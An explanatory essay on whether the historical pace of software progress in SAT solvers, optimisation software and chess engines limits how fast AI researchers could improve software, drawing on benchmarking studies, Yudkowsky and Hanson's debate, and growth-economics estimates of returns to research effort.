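# Does the pace of software progress under human researchers limit its pace under AI researchers?

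## What do the histories of solvers and chess engines show?

Software progress is the part of progress in computing that comes from better programs, which get the same result with less computation or a better result with the same computation. Researchers have measured it for decades in a few fields, including logic solvers, optimisation software and computer chess, and have found fairly steady gains. Forecasters use this record as a reference point for how quickly AI systems could improve software, including AI software. But human researchers, whose numbers grew slowly, produced nearly all of these gains, so people dispute how far the record applies to research done by AI.

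### The programs and their scores

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a logical formula and decides whether some choice of true and false values for its variables makes the formula true. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with three variables and four conditions: at least one variable is true, at least one is false, either the first is false or the second is true, and either the second or the third is true. Making the first two true and the third false meets all four. A person can check the eight combinations by hand, but engineers use solvers to check chip designs and software, where formulas can have tens of thousands of variables. The solver guesses a variable's value, works out which other values must follow, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Grasp, a solver from 1996, added a step that most leading solvers still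 use. It turns each contradiction into a new condition, so the search avoids the same dead end later.

Linear programming looks for the best value of a quantity, such as the lowest cost of a delivery plan, where that quantity and all the constraints are sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. Mixed-integer programming also requires some variables, such as the number of lorries, to be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. A typical solver first ignores this requirement and solves the easier linear problem. If the solution uses 3.5 lorries, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with at most three lorries and one with at least four, and repeats the procedure on each. It drops any branch that cannot beat the best plan found so far.

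A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best of them. Its strength is measured on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings determines the score each can expect. A player rated *d* points higher can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points available in their games, which is about 57 percent for a 50-point lead and about 76 percent for a 200-point lead.

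Progress in these programs is unusually easy to measure. A formula or a delivery problem from 2002 is as hard today as it was then, and SAT researchers have used one file format since 1993, so programs from different decades can read the same problems. Since 2002, a regular public contest, the SAT Competition, has run all entries on the same machines. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) reports that at least three quarters of the contest's problems in recent years were new, and that no research group could supply more than 14 of the 400. The contest's usual score is PAR-2, a solver's average running time with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit, so lower scores are better. Under a limit of 5,000 seconds, a solver that finishes one problem in 100 seconds and fails on another scores 5,050. In 2025, a solver called MallobSat won the parallel track with a PAR-2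 of 394.56 and 337 problems solved. The equivalent for chess is public rating lists, whose organisers play engines against each other continually.

### Separating programs from machines

The simplest way to separate better software from faster chips is to run old and new programs on the same machine. Biere and colleagues did this with 24 SAT solvers released between 1992 and 2022, most of them contest winners, on six sets of contest problems. The recent solvers beat the old ones on every set, with minor exceptions in the order. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all build solvers or help run the competition, and that developers tune new solvers on past contest problems. Their best answer to the concern about tuning is that the pattern also holds on the 2002 problems, which a developer in 2022 had little reason to tune for.

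A natural way to measure software gains in chess is by how much computing power they save. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tracks how much less computation each version of the open-source engine Stockfish needs to play at a given strength. But the result can depend on the hardware used for the comparison. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed testing in both directions. The first test runs the old engine on the hardware of its own day and measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. The second runs the new engine on new hardware and measures how much computing power the old engine needs to match it.

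Testing a new engine on old hardware can give a very different ratio from testing an old engine on new hardware, because programmers write each engine for the machines they expect people to own. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that Stockfish 8, rated about 3,400 under tournament conditions, still played at around 3,000 with the computing power of a 300 MHz Pentium II. That was an ordinary processor in 1997, the year IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke took up the reverse case. Each further increase in computing power adds fewer Elo points, until the gain approaches zero. An old engine may therefore need a vast amount of hardware to match a new one, which makes software progress look very large.

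### Grace's survey of six fields

Grace (2013), *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, is the usual starting point for rates of software progress. Katja Grace wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. She gathered the data she could find on how existing algorithms had improved, to learn how quickly AI might improve once its intelligence depended on better algorithms. By her summary, SAT solvers got 5 to 15 percent better each year. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with roughly half of that due to hardware. Some mixed-integer programming software about doubled in speed every year. Programs for the board game Go gained about one stone (a step in the game's handicap system) a year. Factoring records also grew, but she could not say how much of that was due to hardware. In the fields where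 she could compare the two, gains from software were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware.

These numbers are rough. For SAT, Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in two successive contests between 2007 and 2011. After two years, the best solver needed on average 65 percent of the earlier time, a reduction of 19 percent a year, which is above her headline range. In her tables, times for randomly generated problems fell by 12 percent a year at the easier end and 29 percent at the harder end. Among the other problems, times fell by 24 percent a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds, but by only 9 percent for those that had taken less than one second.

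Hardware's share of progress in chess is even less certain. Grace based her estimate of about half partly on what happened when a Swedish rating list changed its computers, and partly on a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling processor speed adds about 60 Elo points. If speeds double every two years, that rule attributes 30 of the 50 points gained each year to hardware, which is roughly consistent with her estimate but too imprecise to confirm it. The total yearly gain is more certain. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the Swedish ratings as a straight line, with one jump in 2008 worth about four years of ordinary progress. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the overall figure of 50 to 100 percent "with low confidence" and adds no data from after 2013.

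Grace also warned that her fields were not a fair sample. People report on algorithms that improve quickly and build benchmarks where they expect progress, so she advised readers to treat many of the estimates as "optimistic rather than representative". Mixed-integer programming, the fastest field in her list, drew attention because it had sped up so much. Her SAT data show the same effect. João Marques-Silva, one of the creators of Grasp, chose a set of problems in hindsight to show how much solvers had improved. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 2001, on hardware that Grace could not identify. Nothing in the contest results comes near that pace. Grace therefore trusted competitions more than retrospective surveys. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which later reviewed such studies, also found uneven progress, with "some domains stagnating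 while others improve rapidly".

### Two later measurements

Grace mostly worked from other people's published results. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran the programs themselves, on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a server from 2019. They gave three old and three new solvers the same 200 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per problem. Working copies of early solvers were hard to find, because the source code of several had been lost and some surviving programs would no longer run. The table shows how many problems each solver solved.

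| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old machine solved an average of 94 problems, while old solvers on the new machine solved 80. Counting every problem solved by at least one of the three solvers in a group, the two groups tied at 124. Fichte and his co-authors concluded that there was "no clear winner" and that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. In a 2023 article, Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues cited the same experiment as evidence that algorithmic progress "dominates", a stronger claim than the tie supports.

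The averages also suggest that credit may not divide cleanly between hardware and software. Old solvers on the old machine finished about 53 problems. The new machine alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, but both together added 138. MapleSat19, the best solver on modern hardware, did worse on the old machine than the other two new solvers, and the authors suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern processors. The choice of problems also matters, because the experiment needed problems that old solvers or old machines had some chance of finishing. This excluded the enormous formulas that only recent solvers could have finished.

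Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) made the best measurement for optimisation software, in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They ran the leading solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on one modern computer, and kept each generation's fastest time for each problem. On problems that both generations could finish within 24 hours, the newer software was about nine times faster at linear programming and about 50 times faster at mixed-integer programming. Much of the gain in mixed-integer programming came from searching fewer branches. On one test problem, the old software searched 687,056 branches and the new software searched 915. They estimate that hardware became about 20 times faster over the same period. Counted in doublings, software therefore gained about three quarters as much as hardware in linear programming and 1.3 times as much in mixed-integer programming,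 a little better than Grace's range.

A factor of 50 over twenty years is 22 percent a year, whereas Grace's yearly doubling would have produced a factor of about a million. Other published figures fall between these two rates. Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, has presented a speed-up of 3.5 million from software alone between 1990 and 2019, which *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces. Koch and colleagues also cite a test of CPLEX versions from 1991 and 2007 in which the average speed-up was 68, or about 30 percent a year.

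Much of this spread probably comes from problems that the old program never finishes. Koch and colleagues show how much freedom these give to whoever does the sums. They took one set of mixed-integer problems and counted each failure as if the solver had finished exactly at the time limit. With a limit of one hour the speed-up came out at 37, and with a limit of 24 hours at 335. When they counted each failure as a hundred times the 24-hour limit, it rose to 8,125. The programs were the same throughout. (PAR-2 depends on the time limit in the same way. That does little harm when it ranks solvers within one contest, but it makes the score a poor gauge of speed-ups across decades.)

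Their preferred factor of 50 avoids the trick by leaving out the unfinished problems, so it misses the newly solvable ones, which they regard as the main achievement. No old solver could finish 149 of the 240 problems in a standard collection within a full day on a modern computer, while the new solvers typically needed under two minutes. That gain cannot be accurately expressed as a speed-up. But developers had tuned the newer solvers on these same collections, which somewhat overstates their improvement.

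### From the past pace to a future one

In the fields with good data, software improved by roughly 10 to 100 percent a year for decades, about as fast as hardware. People infer from this gradual progress that software developed by AI systems should also improve gradually. Grace offered a version of this argument. She wrote that if algorithms reliably double in quality every six months to five years, one might expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems keep improving the software of AI, to take six months to five years. But she added that AI researchers could be more productive, more numerous and better funded than human ones, so past rates are "not necessarily strong indicators" of later ones.

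People who appeal to the historical record may be making different claims. Some use it as a forecast, taking the usual yearly gain as the best guess for next year's. In chess, this would have worked well for most of the period since the 1960s, through many changes of machine and technique. But the forecast is reliable only if whatever drove the trend continues as before. Grace similarly assumed that the effort going into a field stays roughly stable over a few years. That is reasonable for human research, but much less so for a field in which AI labour suddenly becomes plentiful.

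Treating the record as a ceiling makes the far stronger claim that software cannot improve much faster than this, whoever does the research. Rates of improvement cannot establish that by themselves. We would also need to know that more research effort would have sped up progress only a little, and none of these studies varied the effort. The closest support comes from Koch and colleagues, who remark that each new idea in their field helps with a smaller share of problems than the one before. But they add that solvers still improve significantly with every release, and a larger workforce can still speed up progress in a field that is getting harder.

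On its own, then, the record seems to be weak evidence. It does show that mature programs still had plenty of room to improve. Mixed-integer solvers were already commercial products in 2001, and their successors were 50 times faster on the same hardware. The record also makes a sudden leap somewhat less likely than it would seem to someone unfamiliar with these fields. How much less likely depends on how much research the steady gains took, and there is little data on that. Grace wanted to know how much improvement a year of one intelligent person's time produces, but she collected mostly results because effort is so hard to trace. For instance, Robert Houdart wrote Houdini, the top-rated chess engine of 2013, by himself, but he credited much of its strength to ideas from two open-source engines that other people had built.

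## Why might a record set by human researchers not limit AI researchers?

A graph of solver speed by year doesn't show how much work went into making solvers faster. Progress comes from that work, and time is a fair substitute for it only while the amount done each year stays level or changes slowly. The input argument is therefore that past rates of software progress depended on slowly growing human effort and need not continue when AI does the research. Research input here means anything used to find improvements, including researchers' time, AI labour and computing power for tests.

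### Engineers and the calendar

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument about computer chips. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had drawn a graph extending Moore's Law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every 18 months. It showed a $1,000 computer becoming as powerful as a human brain, later a thousand times as powerful, and later a billion times, all on the same trend line. Yudkowsky recalls asking him why the trend should keep its old pace once such minds existed. Kurzweil replied that those minds were what would keep it going. He also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the minds' ability to improve them.

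Yudkowsky argues that transistors shrink because of engineers' work, so the pace of Moore's law should be "a function of the engineers" rather than of calendar time. If the engineers worked faster, transistors should shrink faster than the old eighteen-month trend predicts.

Past measurements cannot settle whether the pace of progress under human researchers would limit AI researchers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), an earlier blog post, Yudkowsky pointed out that the history of chips fits two hypotheses equally well. Chip speeds may have grown exponentially with calendar time or with the time researchers spent thinking and experimenting. Human brains ran at the same speed throughout, so thinking time increased in step with calendar time. If we prefer the second hypothesis, it is because we know something about how chips are designed.

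To show how much the results of the two can differ, he imagines researchers who are programs running on the chips they design. They take 18 months to double the chips' speed, after which they think twice as fast. The next doubling takes another 18 months of their own time but only 9 calendar months, and the one after that takes 4.5 calendar months. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, and by then computing speed would have passed every finite limit.

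The same example can be solved with calculus. Here *x* is subjective time, the time the researchers experience, and *t* is calendar time. With suitable units, the old trend makes computing speed equal to e^x. For human researchers, *x* and *t* advance together, so speed grows exponentially in calendar time. Researchers who run on their own chips gain subjective time in proportion to the chips' speed, so dx/dt = e^x. Rearranging gives e^(−x) dx = dt, and integrating gives e^(−x) = c − t, where *c* is a constant. Speed is therefore 1/(c − t), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches *c*. If the doubling time starts at 18 months, *c* is about 26 months. This is shorter than the 36 months in the first version because these researchers speed up continuously, while those in the first version speed up only after each doubling finishes.

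Yudkowsky draws only the qualitative conclusion that research should go substantially faster than the old trend if researchers can speed up their own thinking. He does not offer the scenario as a forecast. Physical limits would stop the curve, and in the blog post he calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". By 2013 he also no longer expected Moore's Law to matter much for AI, because an AI could improve its algorithms or spread to existing machines long before anyone finished a new chip factory. The argument therefore applies more naturally to software than to chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise examines whether AI research done by AI could keep accelerating on a fixed amount of hardware.

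The blog post also covers interruptions in progress. Faster researchers would still hit every plateau in the human record, but each would end sooner. Suppose chips stagnate until researchers have put in ten more years of work. If the researchers run at 64 times human speed, those ten years pass in about eight weeks.

One reader objected that chip engineers already use computers, so the old trend must already include the feedback from faster computers to chip design. Yudkowsky estimated that engineers with ten-year-old machines would need perhaps 19 months per doubling and engineers with machines from ten years ahead would need 17, though he said both figures were guesses. By contrast, researchers who themselves ran on chips six doublings ahead would work 64 times as fast. A commenter replied that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such old machines, and Yudkowsky answered that Intel,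 the chip maker, would pay to link many of them together.

A more serious weakness is that Yudkowsky attributes the steady doubling to researchers working at a constant speed and ignores how many of them there were, although he notes elsewhere in the report that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive generations of chips. If each doubling takes more work than the last, researchers who think twice as fast will not reach the next one in half the time unless their numbers keep growing too. In the blog post, this problem doesn't arise because the entire economy runs on the chips, so hiring and investment speed up along with thought. If only the researchers ran on the chips, successive doublings would not necessarily take 18, 9 and 4.5 months.

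### The Lucas critique and the outside view

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s. For years, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. Governments seemed able to reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas complained that the idea of a permanent boom through permanent inflation had gone "from obvious fallacy to cornerstone of the theory of economic policy". As Yudkowsky tells it, the curve had appeared while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect higher prices, and the curve shifted.

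The Lucas critique holds that a pattern observed under one regime can fail when the regime changes, because the people whose behaviour produced it start to behave differently. For example, nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, so a statistician with only that record would find no sign that guards prevent robberies. Removing the guards would still be unwise, because people might then try to rob it. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists therefore look for causes that should stay the same under it, such as what people want and what technology allows.

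For software, the regime is the kind of researcher who does the work. Yudkowsky proposes describing how chess engines improve with computing power and programmers' hours, rather than over time. That relationship might still hold if the programmers changed.

Yudkowsky also speculates that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with Moore's Law because the industry expected it to. The trend would then have stayed steady partly because managers spent whatever was needed to meet it, even as the difficulty of making progress rose and fell. This would closely resemble Lucas's case, because a policy would be keeping the trend steady. He knew of no accessible data that would confirm this.

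But the critique is only a reason to be cautious about one way of forecasting. A relationship that could break may hold, or change only slightly. Economists still disagree about how much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s Lucas's reasoning explains.

People who trust the long trend can appeal to the outside view, a term from experimental psychology for predicting from similar past cases. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they plan this year's trips. The more detail they imagine, the more optimistic and less accurate they become. People planning a project are also often less accurate than outsiders who have only seen similar projects. A forecaster who extends a forty-year curve is taking the outside view, while one who reasons about how machine researchers would spend their days is taking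 the inside view and risks the same errors.

Yudkowsky raises the objection himself through an imagined critic. The critic says that the number of transistors on a chip is a solid observation, but nobody has ever measured the "difficulty" of chip design or the "knowledge" of its engineers. The critic argues that if one forecaster can invent such quantities, another can invent different ones and get an entirely different answer, so it is better to extend the curve we can see.

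He replies with an extreme case. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he argues that physics allows thinking at least a million times as fast as ours. Minds at that speed would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Hardly anyone would expect them to still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips, which is enough to show that the pace of progress does not depend on calendar time alone. The example is much less useful for judging a modest change, such as researchers who work three times as fast but still have to wait for their experiments to run.

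The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, raised a subtler objection than the imagined critic's, which was that Yudkowsky relied on untested abstractions. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson accepted that all reasoning uses abstractions, which keep some details and drop others. But he thought people could invent them far too easily, so he wanted them tested on familiar cases before anyone applied them to distant ones. He preferred the concepts of growth economics, "vetted over decades by thousands of researchers", to Yudkowsky's new ones. Commenting on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he called its model "extremely stark" and said that it left out items found in even the simplest growth models. In a later essay, *Vet Abstractions*, he said that his main criticism of discussions of AI risk was their reliance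 on untested abstractions.

Yudkowsky answered that one can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates either by observing that it killed everyone else who drank it, or by knowing enough biochemistry to work out what it will do to his muscles, even if nobody has drunk it before. He thought only the second kind of reasoning could handle something as new as AI that improves AI. He also asked Hanson how an observer who knew only the Earth's history before humans could have used tested abstractions to foresee what humans would do. Hanson conceded that some such observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast.

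The outside view doesn't necessarily predict that the old pace will continue, either. Hanson's own version compares AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which led to faster growth. He inferred that after the next such transition the world economy might double every week to every month, compared with about every fifteen years today. Kurzweil used Moore's Law as his comparison and predicted steady exponential growth. A participant in an online discussion used past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true, and predicted no transformation. Yudkowsky objects that nobody can say which comparison is right without some theory of what causes growth, though he admits that complicated theories are hard to fit to limited data.

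### A law of motion for research

Growth economics, the field that Hanson recommended, already has an equation in which progress depends on research effort. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies, and others have since applied it to farming, medicine and computer hardware. Erdil and colleagues, whose work on Stockfish measured how much computing power each version saves, apply it to software. The equation, or law of motion, is

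(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

*A* is the efficiency of the software, and *I* is research input. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly that rate responds to research input at a given moment. Doubling the input doubles the rate if λ = 1, raises it by 41 percent if λ = 0.5, and leaves it unchanged if λ = 0. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly progress gets harder as efficiency rises. If β = 0.5, software that is four times as efficient improves at half the rate for the same input.

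These exponents replace the "difficulty" that the imagined critic disliked with something people can test against data. The critic's own view is the special case in which both exponents are zero. The right side is then just θ, and efficiency grows at a fixed rate regardless of research spending. So extending the old curve without regard to who does the research also assumes a value for λ.

Erdil and colleagues advise using the law with a measure of *A* that should eventually grow exponentially when research input does. For chess engines, the computing power saved is a reasonable choice, but Elo points are unsuitable because engines gained a fairly constant 50 of them a year.

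Suppose now that efficiency grows at a steady rate. The left side of the equation is then constant, so A^(−β)·I^λ must be constant too. Its logarithm, −β ln A + λ ln I, does not change over time, and the derivative of ln A is simply the growth rate of *A*. Writing g_A and g_I for the growth rates of efficiency and research input, we get −β·g_A + λ·g_I = 0, or

g_A = (λ/β)·g_I = r·g_I

The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If research input grows by 5 percent a year and r is 2, efficiency grows by 10 percent a year. A workforce that stops growing still finds improvements, but at a falling rate, because each gain makes the next one harder. Yudkowsky remarks that chips improved faster than the investment behind them grew, which would mean that r was above 1 for chips.

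In steady growth, only the ratio of λ to β matters. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 has the same r, 2, as a field with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1. If research input grows by 5 percent a year in both, they produce the same record, a smooth rise of 10 percent a year, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. But if AI labour then raises research input tenfold overnight, and input goes on growing by 5 percent a year from there, the law of motion gives these results:

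| | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.2, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate before the jump | 10% a year | 10% a year |
| Growth rate just after it | 100% a year | 16% a year |
| Growth rate ten years later | 22% a year | 15% a year |
| Efficiency after ten years, compared with the old trend | 21 times | 1.7 times |

Growth in both fields would eventually return to 10 percent a year, with efficiency a hundred times what the old trend would have given. The first field would be halfway there after about 22 years and the second after about 170.

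Even the tenfold jump would not make efficiency itself jump. Solving the equation shows that A^β rises in proportion to I^λ added up over time, so a sudden change in effort alters the slope of the efficiency curve but not its height at that moment. Gradual changes in effort produce an even smoother curve. The curve has no break for any value of λ, including zero. We should therefore expect steady gains like those in the survey of solvers and chess engines if research input grew steadily, whether or not more of it would have helped.

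### How much faster?

Grace had warned that past rates of progress might not carry over to AI researchers, and proposed studying how progress depends on effort in present-day fields, because some receive far more effort than others. Researchers could use that variation to estimate λ, which they cannot do from a single smooth trend.

The input argument rebuts the claim that the old pace is a ceiling, but it does not establish what the new pace would be. People who think λ is 1 and people who think it is 0.2 can both accept the argument and still expect very different amounts of progress in a decade. It is also hard to show that λ is above zero. Erdil and colleagues say that any serious measure of research input should at least fit the record better than an equation that ignores research input, but that often none does. This is only weak support for the calendar view, because research effort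 that rises smoothly is hard to distinguish from the passing of time. The poor fit may also mean that the researchers measured the wrong input. Counting programmers, for example, may miss growth in the computing power they use to test their ideas.

The pace would also depend on whether AI research means more researchers, faster ones or better ones. Yudkowsky expects the least from greater numbers and the most from better-designed minds, though he admits to "considerable handwaving". He thinks human science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, which has grown greatly since 1970 without a matching rise in real progress. If the cause is that problems are getting harder, or that important discoveries have to come one after another, he accepts that AI researchers working in parallel would not do much better than human ones. But the cause may instead be human habits, such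 as clinging to old theories until retirement, which AI systems might not share. So one can accept the input argument and still expect little from a million copies of an ordinary researcher. Using a single λ for all research input means counting a million researchers the same as one who thinks a million times as fast, because both put in the same number of hours.

How hard it is to find the next improvement depends on what the improvement is and what people already know, so it would be a strange coincidence if research became much harder just as AI systems took it over. Kurzweil seemed to assume that research would get harder just as researchers got better, which would preserve the old pace, but Yudkowsky calls this "a specific unsupported miraculous irregularity". If research became much harder only later, AI systems would first make all the gains available up to that point.

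This is a good argument against a sudden wall, but rising difficulty can still slow AI researchers without any coincidence. When progress makes further progress harder, faster researchers reach the hard problems sooner. In the table, the growth rate in the more responsive field falls from 100 to 22 percent within ten years for this reason alone, although by then the field is far ahead of its old trend.

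An AI system good enough to do research is itself a product of software progress, so the people or programs that built it may have already used up the easiest improvements to AI software. Yudkowsky lists whether this happens among the questions he would most like answered. The worry applies less readily to SAT solvers or delivery planning, where easy improvements may remain when capable AI researchers arrive.

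## How fast did research effort grow, and how much did progress depend on it?

The input argument requires that research effort grew slowly in the past, at least compared with what AI labour could add, and that progress responded to that effort. Erdil and colleagues collected data on both for SAT solvers, linear programming and the chess engine Stockfish, and for two branches of AI. Effort did grow slowly in the older fields. Evidence that progress responded to it is much harder to find, and the best evidence, from chess, is about computing power more than people.

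### Counting authors

For solvers, Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting the different people who published papers on Boolean satisfiability or linear programming. They used OpenAlex, a public database that labels research papers by topic. For computer vision, they counted only papers also labeled as deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They also looked at reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and becomes more efficient when it needs fewer trials.

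The growth rates of these groups have to be calculated from two columns in their tables. One gives the time software efficiency took to double, and the other gives the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the number of authors. For SAT solvers, they assume that efficiency doubled every two years, which is a continuous growth rate of (ln 2)/2, or 35 percent a year. The ratio is 4.17, so the number of authors grew by 35/4.17, or about 8 percent a year. For linear programming, Koch and colleagues measured a ninefold speed-up over twenty years, or 11 percent a year. The ratio is 1.51, so the number of authors grew by about 7 percent a year.

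| Field | Period | Efficiency, growth per year | Authors, growth per year | Authors at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 35% | 8% | 6 times |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 11% | 7% | 4 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 76% | 46% | 6 times |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 92% | 64% | almost 600 times |

In the two solver fields, the number of authors doubled every eight to ten years, so Grace's assumption that effort stays roughly stable would fail over a period this long. This growth was also faster than in research generally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2015, which is a doubling about every 16 years.

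Growth of 8 percent a year is slow, though, compared with how fast AI labour might grow. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI systems do all AI research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. They note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. At 8 percent a year, the number of people writing SAT papers would take about 55 years.

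The premise that research effort grows slowly is false for AI itself. Some of the 600-fold growth in computer vision probably comes from the choice of label, because few vision papers used deep learning in 2012 and so the count started near zero. But figures from AI companies also show rapid growth. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year and its spending on computing power at 1.3, which multiplies staff by 2.3 and spending by 3.7 every year. A forecaster who uses the recent pace of AI progress as a baseline is therefore using a pace that already reflects a very fast-growing research effort.

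Across the four fields, efficiency rose fastest where the number of authors rose fastest. This is roughly the comparison Grace had proposed, and the result fits the idea that effort drives progress. But four fields is a very small sample, "efficiency" means something different in each, and researchers tend to move into fields that are already improving.

### Returns to research in solvers

Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate r, the returns to research effort, from a single observation for each field, its average rate of software progress. They started with a deliberately vague assumption that gave r a 90 percent chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5, then updated it on that observation. The median estimate was 3.54 for SAT solvers, with a 90 percent interval from 1.28 to 6.90, and 1.08 for linear programming, with an interval from 0.25 to 3.10. Taken at face value, these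 medians imply that doubling the number of authors would eventually make SAT solvers about twelve times as efficient and linear programming software about twice as efficient.

One observation can narrow a vague assumption, but it cannot show whether the law of motion fits the field at all. Erdil and colleagues say so and call their conclusions tentative. Later works, including *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), have often reused Erdil and colleagues' estimates, so agreement among works that do so is not extra evidence.

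The SAT estimate of returns is the highest of any field's, but it also rests on the least reliable measure of progress. Nobody measured the two-year doubling time behind it. Erdil and colleagues took it from the statement by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. The experiment with old and new solvers counted solved problems and ended in a tie, which is weak evidence for a growth rate of 35 percent a year. If SAT solvers had improved by 5 to 15 percent a year, as in Grace's summary, dividing by the same author growth would give an r of only 0.6 to 1.7.

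For linear programming, by contrast, the ninefold speed-up probably understates progress, because it leaves out the problems that only the newer software could finish.

### Stockfish and its volunteers

Chess has much better data because of Fishtest, a network of volunteers whose computers test developers' changes to the chess engine Stockfish. According to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, each volunteer's machine downloads the current engine and the altered one, plays a batch of games between them in the background and uploads the results. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as their measure of research input. To measure efficiency, they converted Stockfish's Elo gains into savings in computing power, counting about 99 points as equal to a doubling of computing power. This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency from 2013 onwards, compared with a single growth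 rate for each of the solver fields.

Testing grew by 23 percent a year and efficiency by 55 percent. The best fit to the law of motion was λ = 0.392 (standard error 0.079) and β = 0.476 (standard error 0.066). The ratio r = λ/β was 0.825 (standard error 0.15).

Erdil and colleagues then tested whether research input helped explain the data at all. They compared their fit with a version in which λ is zero, so efficiency improves regardless of testing. If that version were true, a difference in fit as large as the one they found would occur by chance about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004). They also fitted both versions to the first 80 percent of the data and used them to predict the rest. The version with research input gave the remaining data about 16 times the probability that the other version did, which they regard as only a slight advantage. These results are still the clearest sign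 in any of these records that software improves faster when more research goes into it.

Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55 percent a year by the 23 percent growth in testing gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This division gives the right r only when growth is steady, and on the fitted exponents Stockfish's growth was far from steady. Testing that grows by 23 percent a year could sustain efficiency growth of 0.825 × 23, or about 19 percent. Stockfish improved nearly three times as fast, so the fit implies that it was using up relatively easy gains and would slow down unless testing grew faster. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary from the research group where Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho worked, puts more weight on the chess estimate than on the others because the chess data are better.

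The value of r also depends on how one converts Elo points into efficiency. Under Grace's rule of thumb from chess forums, 60 points for each doubling of speed, each point would represent a larger efficiency gain. For the same games, efficiency growth would rise to about 91 percent a year, β would fall to 0.29 and r would rise to 1.36. The estimate of λ would stay at 0.392, because it describes how the rate of progress changes with testing, and rescaling the measure of progress multiplies every rate by the same number. λ is therefore the more robust of the two results for judging how much extra research speeds up progress.

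### Tests are not people

Chess is harder than SAT to use as evidence about a human workforce, because the SAT data count authors while Fishtest's daily count measures experiments run on donated machines. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish* page lists 162 developers and 1,130 testers in June 2018, and 363 developers and 2,226 testers in July 2024. Developers grew by about 13 percent a year and testers by 11 percent, roughly half the rate at which tests grew, although the periods covered by the headcounts and the test counts only partly overlap. If developers were the right measure of input and had grown at that rate throughout, simple division would give an r of about 4 instead of 2.4.

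The number of programmers and the amount of computer time may also have grown together. When Fishtest began, lucasart hoped in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* that a public scoreboard would encourage volunteers to compete in lending computer time, and that open testing would draw more talented programmers to the project. If both happened, the number of tests partly reflects the number of programmers, and the fitted λ mixes the effects of more tests and more programmers.

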